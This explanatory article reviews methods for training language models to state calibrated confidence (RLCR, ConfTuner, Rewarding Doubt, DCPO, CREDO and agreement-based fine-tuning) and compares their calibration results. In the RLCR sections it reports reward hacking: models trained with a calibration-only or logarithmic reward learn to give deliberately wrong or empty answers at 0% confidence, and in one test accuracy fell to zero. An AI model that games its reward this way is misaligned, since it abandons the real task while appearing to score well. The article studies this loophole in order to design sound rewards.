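The signed gap and AUROC together identify each of these five models. The gap separates the untrained, half-updated and overcautious models from one another and from the constant and calibrated models, and AUROC separates the constant model from the calibrated one. The Brier score and log score also differ across all five, but neither shows what is wrong with a model. The fraction of the gap closed, λ, is 0.5 for the half-updated model and 1.5 for the overcautious one. It is 1 for both the constant and the calibrated model because it depends only on averages.

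Outside this example, the signed gap and AUROC are not sufficient. The model that states 70% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones has a signed gap of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the calibrated model, but its ECE of 0.20 shows that it is miscalibrated. The smallest safe set is therefore the signed gap, ECE and AUROC, reported alongside accuracy.

The slope is worth adding when ECE is well above the size of the signed gap, since it shows whether confidence varies too much or too little. The model that states 70% and 50% has a slope of 3.59, so its confidence should vary more. A model that stated 99% and 21% would also have a signed gap of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81, but its slope would be 0.51, so its confidence should vary less.

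## How is a model trained to state its confidence?

A model should state the probability that its answer is correct, but for a single answer, a grader can observe only whether it was right. A correct answer that had a 70% chance of being right looks the same as one that had a 95% chance. Some training methods therefore estimate the probability first and then teach the model to state it. Others skip the estimate and score the stated confidence against the outcome, using a proper scoring rule so that stating the true probability earns the best expected score.

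### Writing a target number into the examples

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, took the first route with GPT-3. They divided addition and subtraction problems into about 100 sub-tasks by features such as the number of digits. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each, and its accuracy on a sub-task became the confidence label for every question in it. If it got 21% of a sub-task right, all 100 examples ended with "Confidence: 21%", whether the answer was right or wrong. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these roughly 10,000 examples.

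The confidence label is the model's average accuracy on a group of questions, so it can be badly wrong for any one of them. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

For a model to learn to write intermediate confidence numbers, its training labels have to include them. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies of its labels. If each right answer were labeled "100%" and each wrong one "0%", then on questions it gets right 70% of the time, the model would learn to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. If it then always wrote its most probable number, it would state 100% on all of those questions.

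Agreement among repeated answers gives a target for each question instead of each type of question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B in this way:

1. The model answers each training question several times.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the target answer, and the share of samples that match it becomes the agreement score. For short free-text answers, a language model first groups different wordings of the same answer.
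3. The researchers look up how often answers with that agreement score are actually right, and use this accuracy as the target confidence.
4. They add a little random noise, so that the model does not simply memorize a few fixed values.

The third step matters because answers with 70% agreement might be right only 55% of the time, in which case the target should be 55%. This conversion is safest to work out on held-out questions, which were not used to train the model. A model that has seen the answers will be right unusually often at every level of agreement, so the targets would be too high for new questions.

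Repeated sampling is needed only to build the training data. After training, the model states its confidence in a single answer. But a misconception that the model repeats in every sample gets the same confidence target as a fact it knows well, because both have 100% agreement.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Individual outcomes can serve as labels if the confidence is a probability inside the model rather than a written number. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had open-weight models answer questions, graded the answers, and then trained each model to judge whether its answer was correct. In one version, the model reads the question and its answer and chooses between two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes". The probability of "yes" is the confidence, and the loss is the logarithmic score. On questions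 that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, this loss is lowest when the probability of "yes" is 0.7.

Kapoor and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. Their main experiments used about 20,000 graded answers, but a thousand were enough to beat methods without training. They also added a penalty for differing from the original model's predictions, which reduced the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11. Finally, they applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one constant, chosen to fit the outcomes of 2,000 held-out examples. This is equivalent to a Cox regression with the intercept fixed at zero, so it can correct confidence that is too extreme or not extreme enough, but it can't move a value across 50%.

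The trained models could also judge other models' answers. This suggests that they learned something about which questions and answers tend to go wrong in general, not only about their own knowledge.

A user of such a model never reads its confidence in the text, because software has to extract the probability and display it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the idea to written percentages. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:", and the method then takes the probability *q* that the model gives to each of the numbers from 0 to 100. The loss is the Brier penalty for each number, weighted by its probability, with *y* again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

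$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

No one has to supply a target, only a grade for the answer. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance *p* of being right. The reason follows from the formula for the expected Brier score. Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

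which is a weighted average of squared distances from *p*, plus a constant. A weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest term. With *p* = 0.667, that term belongs to 67.

This loss also accounts for the distance between numbers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. When the label is "61%", the ordinary loss treats "60%" and "5%" as equally wrong tokens, while the tokenized Brier loss penalizes "5%" far more if the model is usually right. It also penalizes inconsistent answers. If the true chance is 60% and the model writes "30%" half the time and "90%" the other half, its average is correct, but its expected loss is 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it always wrote "60%".

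### Targets from a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A linear probe multiplies each of thousands of activity values by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), linear probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88 in seven of eight models. The same models stated an average confidence of 95–99%, so their internal activity contained information about their errors that their stated confidence did not reflect.

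The remedy is to use the probe's output as the target. The probe produces a probability for each training answer, and supervised fine-tuning with LoRA teaches the model to write that number. Unlike agreement, the probe can assign different targets to two different answers to the same question, and it needs no repeated sampling. The largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, needed to be trained in two stages.

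Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, object to all constructed targets because a model that learns to copy an estimate can be no better than the estimate, and it may copy even a perfectly calibrated probe inaccurately. They and others therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which scores the stated number directly against the outcome.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

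Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual reward for correctness and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence *c*. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
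| 100% | 1 | −1 |

During training, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this 32 times for each question. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for those 32 responses and makes the better ones more likely. One training set consisted of 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt.

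The reward has an obvious potential weakness. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0%, and have no calibration error at all. The RLCR theorem rules this out as the best strategy. It has two parts:

1. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.
2. Among answers stated with that honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

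Both parts follow from one short calculation. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states *c*. The expected value of the first term of the reward is *p*. The expected squared error is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as for any Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For a given answer, *p* is fixed and the expression is highest when *c* = *p*, which proves the first part. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, and this proves the second. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.27 when it states 90%. If the chance is 30%, the average reward is at most 0.09, whatever confidence the model states.

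The correctness term is essential. Without it, the reward for honest confidence would be *p*² − *p*, which is zero when an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and negative in between. A model could then get the highest reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, which is much easier than giving ones that are certain to be right. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training with the calibration term alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Its Brier score and ECE were perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

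The weight of 1 on correctness is only just large enough. In the table, a right answer earns exactly 2*c* more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%. A model that has correctly learned to state low confidence on hard questions therefore gains very little when it occasionally gets one right, whereas an ordinary correctness reward would give it a full point. Some versions of GRPO partly offset this weaker incentive by dividing rewards by their spread within the group, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

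### Why the logarithmic score can reward a wrong answer

The theorem does not hold for every proper scoring rule. Suppose the reward is correctness minus the logarithmic penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward with squared error | Honest reward with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
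| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | +0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model earns more reward on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, than by making an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right. This is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. On such questions, the reward still encourages calibration but no longer gives the model a reason to try to answer correctly.

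With the logarithmic penalty, a larger reward for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a right answer is worth 5 points instead of 1, nonsense is still the better choice when the best available answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the biggest possible difference between the penalties for right and wrong outcomes at the same stated confidence. That difference is at most 1 for squared error, but it has no limit for the logarithmic penalty, since the penalty for being right after stating 0% is infinite. Restricting stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9% would limit the difference to 6.9, so a reward of 7 would be sufficient.

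The researchers tested the prediction on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or give the invalid answer −1 with 0% confidence. Even the best guess usually had well below a 65% chance of being right. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to answer −1 almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with squared error guessed correctly 34% of the time. On real questions, the logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with squared error. In theory, a model could exploit this loophole on any task with hard questions, but it would have to find the loophole during training.

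### Training the confidence separately from the answer

The loophole closes if the reward cannot change the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model first generates an answer, then separately generates a confidence from 0 to 10. A logarithmic reward scores that number, and training treats the answer as fixed and changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. Bani-Harouni and colleagues train the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtract 3 points for a response in the wrong format.

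If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for stating *c* is *p* ln *c* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*). Its slope is

$$\frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

which is positive when *c* is below *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *c* is above *p*. The best confidence is therefore *p*. There is no correctness term because the answer is already settled.

The scale of eleven values changes the result a little. The method caps confidence at 0.1% and 99.9%, so a stated 10 counts as 99.9%. To maximize its expected reward, a model should state 10 only if its chance of being right is above about 98%, and 9 if it is between about 85% and 98%. With squared error, the boundaries would be at 95% and 85%. A model that follows the logarithmic reward perfectly will therefore look slightly underconfident on some of its surest answers.

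When the answer is held fixed, the model doesn't learn to answer better at the same time. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains both accuracy and confidence in a single run, with separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens before the marker, and the reward for confidence affects only those after it.

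They argue for the separation because the two goals can conflict. In an overconfident model whose confidence tends to be higher on right answers, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while a step that improves calibration has to lower it. This does not contradict the RLCR theorem, because the theorem describes the best possible end point, where accuracy and calibration are compatible, and the conflict occurs in the steps toward it. A single reward could therefore have an excellent optimum that a model struggles to reach.

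DCPO also changes the target for confidence. A single outcome (1 for a correct response, 0 for an incorrect one) is a noisy estimate of a probability, so Ma and colleagues take a weighted average of it and the fraction of correct responses to the same question. Suppose six of eight responses are correct and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for an incorrect one. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target.

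Absolute distance is not a proper score, so it can reward miscalibrated confidence. If the model cannot tell which of its eight responses are wrong, it has to state the same confidence for all of them. Stating the average target, 75%, would be calibrated, but absolute distance is smallest at the median target, 87.5%, so the best strategy is to be overconfident by 12.5 points. If only two of the eight are right, the best strategy is to state 12.5% instead of 25%. Squared distance from the same targets would give 75% and 25%. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the method's reward.

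### Making confidence differentiable

In RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and DCPO, the model samples its confidence as text and gets a reward for the number it wrote. The reward shows whether that number did better than others in the group, but not whether it should be higher or lower. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify a second problem in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. When the number a model writes varies from sample to sample, the variance adds to its expected squared error. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation, and the trained models they examined used only a handful of different values across all questions.

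Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens that have no other use, H for high and L for low. At the point where the model would state its confidence, the method takes its raw scores *z* for the two tokens and calculates

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

This value varies smoothly with the model's weights, so calculus gives the exact change in each weight that would bring *c* closer to its target. The loss is the squared difference between *c* and a mixed target like the one in DCPO. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and a written analysis of its uncertainty.

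CREDO also uses the stated confidence to weight responses when training the answer. A response counts for more if its outcome was surprising, such as a failure at 90% confidence or a success at 10%. RLCR does nearly the opposite on hard questions, where an unexpected success gets almost no more reward than a failure.

Even with squared error, CREDO's optimum is not fully calibrated, because the mixed target pulls each answer's confidence towards the average accuracy for its question. Fan and colleagues calculate that, with eight responses per question and equal weights, the best confidence is 56% of the way from the question's average accuracy to the answer's own probability of being correct. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time on a question but, given its reasoning, one response has a 95% chance of being correct and another has a 35% chance, its best strategy is to state about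 86% for the first and 53% for the second. The average confidence over all responses is still correct, but confidence varies too little between them. The benefit of the mixed target is that it is less noisy to train on.

The extracted probability also doesn't appear in the model's text, so it is not a stated confidence. ConfTuner has the model write its confidence as a number and can still compute an exact gradient, because it sums the loss over all 101 possible numbers instead of sampling one. This is practical only when the model can write each number as a single token.

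### What a proper score guarantees

At the optimum of a proper score, the model states the probability that its answer is right, given all the information it can use about the question and the answer. This requires calibration and as much discrimination as that information allows. The constant model in the earlier example is calibrated, but it falls short of the optimum if it can distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

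The guarantee covers only the questions used in training. A model could reach the optimum on those questions and still be badly calibrated on another subject, because the reward does not depend on questions the model never saw.

It also describes the end point of training, but a real model stops after a limited number of steps. Damani and colleagues went through their training questions once, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues twice. With squared error, the early steps bring most of the gain in reward. The penalty for miscalibration is the square of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model that has closed half of every gap has removed three quarters of the penalty. In the earlier example of five models, full calibration would lower the untrained model's Brier score from 0.303 to 0.150, and closing half of every gap lowers it to 0.188. A model can therefore still be quite overconfident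 when its reward curve has nearly levelled off.

The remaining signal is also weak compared with the noise. If a model with 60% accuracy states 75% confidence, stating 60% instead would raise its expected reward by 0.0225 per answer. On a single answer, the change would lower the reward by 0.0975 if the answer is right and raise it by 0.2025 if it is wrong. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.147, more than six times the average gain, so it takes many graded answers for the advantage of stating 60% to become clear.

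Sampling can also keep a model from learning to state confidence values it rarely uses. If a model writes "90%" or "95%" almost every time, 32 responses to a question may not include "40%", so training never compares the reward for stating 40% with the others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that rarely sampled confidence values get almost no gradient. ConfTuner's exact sum only partly solves this, because the gradient on each number's score is still proportional to the probability the model currently gives that number.

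## Are trained models calibrated on familiar and on new questions?

Most trained models state confidence close to their accuracy on questions like those used in training (in-distribution). On other kinds of questions (out-of-distribution), they are usually better calibrated than before training, but their stated confidence still differs considerably from their accuracy.

Training can change a model's average confidence, its accuracy, and the discrimination of its confidence (how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones). Several of the experiments below improved one of these without changing another.

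### RLCR on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on their 20,000 two-paragraph questions from the HotpotQA dataset, once with RLCR and once with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. They tested both trained models on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions, each with the two paragraphs needed to answer it and six irrelevant ones.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
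|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| The same, using the answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Calibration reward on the confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR brought the level of confidence closer to accuracy and made confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. It was 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

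The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is partly due to a weak baseline. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the ordinary model, which nearly always stated between 90% and 100%, got 37% of the questions wrong. It had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output to get a number. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, is a stronger baseline. It came close to RLCR but requires running two models.

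The version with a calibration reward on the confidence only adapts the method in *Rewarding Doubt*. Damani and colleagues took the model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier penalty, applied only to its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. The resulting model has a low ECE (0.08), but its AUROC is barely above chance, and its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than it would get by stating 62% every time. Its stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right overall but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that the earlier training for accuracy alone made the model a poor starting point. *Rewarding Doubt* used a logarithmic reward and different tasks, so the original method may separate right and wrong answers better.

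RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09, and telling the ordinary model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also shortened the RLCR model's outputs from 249 tokens to 113.

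### RLCR on six new datasets

With no further training, the same model then answered questions from six other datasets. Its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. Its average accuracy was 56%, compared with 54% and 53% respectively. Its ECE varied widely between datasets.

| Test set | Questions | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
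|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 4,326 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2,000 | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1,220 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

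ECE is lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is almost the same as on the HotpotQA test, and highest on the hardest and easiest datasets. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR more than tripled ECE, although it raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73. Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinary model was well calibrated there by luck, because it was highly confident about everything and most of its answers were right.

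As in the gestational diabetes study, accuracy limits how much overconfidence and underconfidence can each contribute to the ECE. Overconfidence can contribute at most the share of wrong answers, which is 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, so at least 0.21 of the ECE of 0.30 must come from underconfidence. Underconfidence can contribute at most the share of right answers, which is 0.12 on SimpleQA, so at least 0.22 of the ECE of 0.34 must come from overconfidence.

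The same limits imply that the model's average confidence was between 22% and 46% on SimpleQA and between 61% and 79% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence was therefore lower on SimpleQA, the harder dataset, but by at most 57 points, which is too little to match the 79-point drop in accuracy.

Another test showed overconfidence outside HotpotQA. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct one. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on new datasets, though by less than they did after ordinary training.

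### The same questions as familiar and as new

Comparing HotpotQA with SimpleQA mixes two effects, since SimpleQA is both unfamiliar and much harder. A second RLCR experiment helps separate them. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on some of the same datasets, so each test was familiar to one model and new to the other.

| Test set | ECE, trained on HotpotQA | ECE, trained on mathematics | AUROC, trained on HotpotQA | AUROC, trained on mathematics |
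|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MATH-500 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

On each test set, the model trained on similar questions had the lower ECE, so familiarity matters even when both models answer the same questions. But on both sets of mathematics problems, the model trained on HotpotQA discriminated better between right and wrong answers than the model trained on mathematics. The two models used different prompts and differed in accuracy, so their training data may not explain all of these differences.

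One variant of the mathematics model was better calibrated on new datasets than the plain RLCR version, but less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 detailed uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. It had the best average ECE on new datasets, 0.18 compared with 0.25 for plain RLCR, but its accuracy was 44%, compared with 51%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because of its mathematics training. Adding a one-line warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 50%, but ECE also rose, to 0.21.

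RLCR also worked on two other models trained on HotpotQA, but not equally well. OLMo-2-7B reached an ECE of 0.09 on familiar questions and 0.20 on new ones. Qwen3-8B improved only from 0.36 to 0.23 on familiar questions, but had a lower ECE of 0.17 on new ones. Its accuracy was the same as with ordinary training on both kinds of questions. RLCR can therefore nearly eliminate miscalibration in one model and leave most of it in a newer model from the same family.

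### Training on agreement among answers

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence, using targets based on agreement among ten sampled answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and TriviaQA. For GPT-4.1-mini, they used 2,000 training and 1,000 test questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and 800 training and 559 test questions from TriviaQA.

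| Test set, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 21% | 21% |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 49% | 50% |

Across the three, ECE fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by 0.17, while the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy should stay about the same, because the target answer in training is the model's own most frequent answer.

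The starting figures look worse than they would on an ordinary test. The researchers removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, so that the training data would cover the whole range of agreement, which left mostly hard questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer was right 46% of the time on the full GSM8K set, compared with 23% on the reduced test set. A model that always stated about 96% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.5 on the full set instead of 0.75.

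In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw agreement score, without first converting it to the accuracy observed at that score. AUROC was essentially the same as before, but ECE was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.37 on GSM8K and 0.23 on TriviaQA. The discrimination therefore came from agreement, and the conversion set the level of stated confidence.

The small random noise in the targets had no clear effect on ECE or AUROC, but it made the model use 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 12.

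### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

Steyvers and colleagues then trained each model on all three datasets together and tested it on three others. MetaMedQA has 1,373 medical questions, including some for which the right response is "I don't know". The LegalBench test has 649 questions on legal reasoning. TruthfulQA has 790 questions that offer a choice between the truth and a common misconception.

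| Test set | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, Llama-3.1-70B | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

GPT-4.1-mini's ECE improved by an average of only 0.03 on new questions, compared with 0.57 on familiar ones. Its AUROC rose by 0.05, and its accuracy changed by no more than 4 points on any dataset. Llama-3.1-70B had been about as overconfident as GPT-4.1-mini on medicine and law, but it became much better calibrated on both.

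On TruthfulQA, calibration error rose by 8 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 10 points for Llama. The published tables mark statistical significance only for improvements, so the missing mark does not mean that these increases are noise. A rough calculation suggests that they are real. With 790 questions and an accuracy near 80%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If a model was overconfident before training and underconfident afterwards, any error in measured accuracy counts twice in the change in calibration error. The standard error of that change is then just under 3 points, which is less than half of either increase.

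The models probably became underconfident on TruthfulQA. They answered about 80% of its questions correctly, a much higher share than on the difficult training questions, where most targets were low. For Llama, underconfidence must account for at least part of the calibration error. Llama got 18% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of 0.18 only if it stated 100% confidence on essentially every question. In that case, its AUROC could not have been 0.67. If GPT-4.1-mini went from 10 points too high to 18 points too low, the fraction of the gap closed, λ, was well above 2. The training that corrected severe overconfidence on hard questions would then have overshot on easy ones.

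Calibration does not always get worse on a new subject, however. After training on MMLU-Pro alone, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.04 on TriviaQA, better than the 0.08 of the version trained on TriviaQA. The version trained on TriviaQA transferred poorly, with an ECE of 0.20 on MMLU-Pro and 0.38 on GSM8K, where its accuracy also fell from 21% to 6%. Its average confidence on GSM8K must have been between 32% and 44%, which would have been slightly low for trivia but was far too high for mathematics. The TriviaQA training set was also the smallest and easiest of the three.

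### Rating one answer and comparing two

If a model has a general sense of which questions it can answer, training it to rate its confidence in single answers should also help it compare questions. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which the model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. This task requires the model to discriminate between questions but not to express its confidence as a number. They trained some copies of each model to rate answers, some to compare questions, and some to do both.

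Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare two questions and pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly improved its picks on new datasets. When it got only one of the two right, the chance that it had picked that question rose by 5 percentage points. This training did not improve its ratings of single answers on the same datasets, where ECE did not change and AUROC fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02. Training on ratings did not improve comparisons either.

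Comparison training never showed the model a confidence number, so its failure to improve calibration is not surprising. Its failure to improve AUROC is harder to explain, because comparing answers and rating confidence both depend on knowing which answers are likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned a separate routine for each task. However, some transfer occurred within familiar subjects, where comparison training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for ratings on MMLU-Pro from 0.52 to 0.60.

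Training on ratings and comparisons together produced better ratings on new datasets than training on ratings alone. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.15 on MetaMedQA, from 0.20 to 0.15 on LegalBench and from 0.18 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA, and its average AUROC rose by 0.03. Llama-3.1-70B reached an ECE of 0.05 on medicine and 0.03 on law, as good as on familiar questions, but remained at 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Its comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone. Joint training combines two sets of examples, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

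### ConfTuner on three models

ConfTuner uses the Brier penalty to directly train the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence numbers it writes. Li and colleagues applied it to three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four GPUs.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (familiar) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
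| GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| StrategyQA | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |

The numbers are ECE before and after training. StrategyQA consists of questions whose reasoning steps the model has to work out for itself.

ConfTuner's effect depended heavily on the model. It removed more than 90% of Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA but only a third of Qwen's, although both were trained on the same questions with the same loss. Qwen's remaining ECE of 0.42 on these familiar questions is worse than many untrained models' results. Its confidence did become more informative, with a respectable AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.68 on the new datasets, up from 0.60.

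Discrimination also varied between datasets. Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.74 on TriviaQA but stayed at 0.51 on StrategyQA. Its ECE on StrategyQA still fell by 0.10, so training changed the model's average confidence on that dataset without making its confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues also trained the same three models with two earlier methods to compare them with ConfTuner. After training with SaySelf, which uses agreement among sampled answers, the models had an ECE between 0.34 and 0.55 on HotpotQA. With LACIE, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the ECE was between 0.30 and 0.56. Both methods used many more sampled responses than ConfTuner. These comparisons come from ConfTuner's developers, but they show that fine-tuning on uncertainty doesn't reliably produce calibration even on familiar questions.

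The models also applied what they learned to other ways of expressing confidence. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for percentages. They also asked it to express doubt in ordinary sentences and had GPT-4o convert these into percentages. Its ECE on HotpotQA was then 0.16 instead of 0.04, but its calibration was only slightly worse on the new datasets.

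The same Llama model could also judge GPT-4o's answers. Its confidence in them had an ECE of 0.11 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. On TruthfulQA the figures were 0.16 and 0.31. On GSM8K and StrategyQA, where GPT-4o was already well calibrated, the two ECEs were almost the same.

### From familiar to new questions

The table gives the main results from all three studies, averaged over test sets. The "before" value for RLCR comes from the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, and for the other methods it comes from the model before fine-tuning.

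| Method | Model | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | OLMo-2-7B | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
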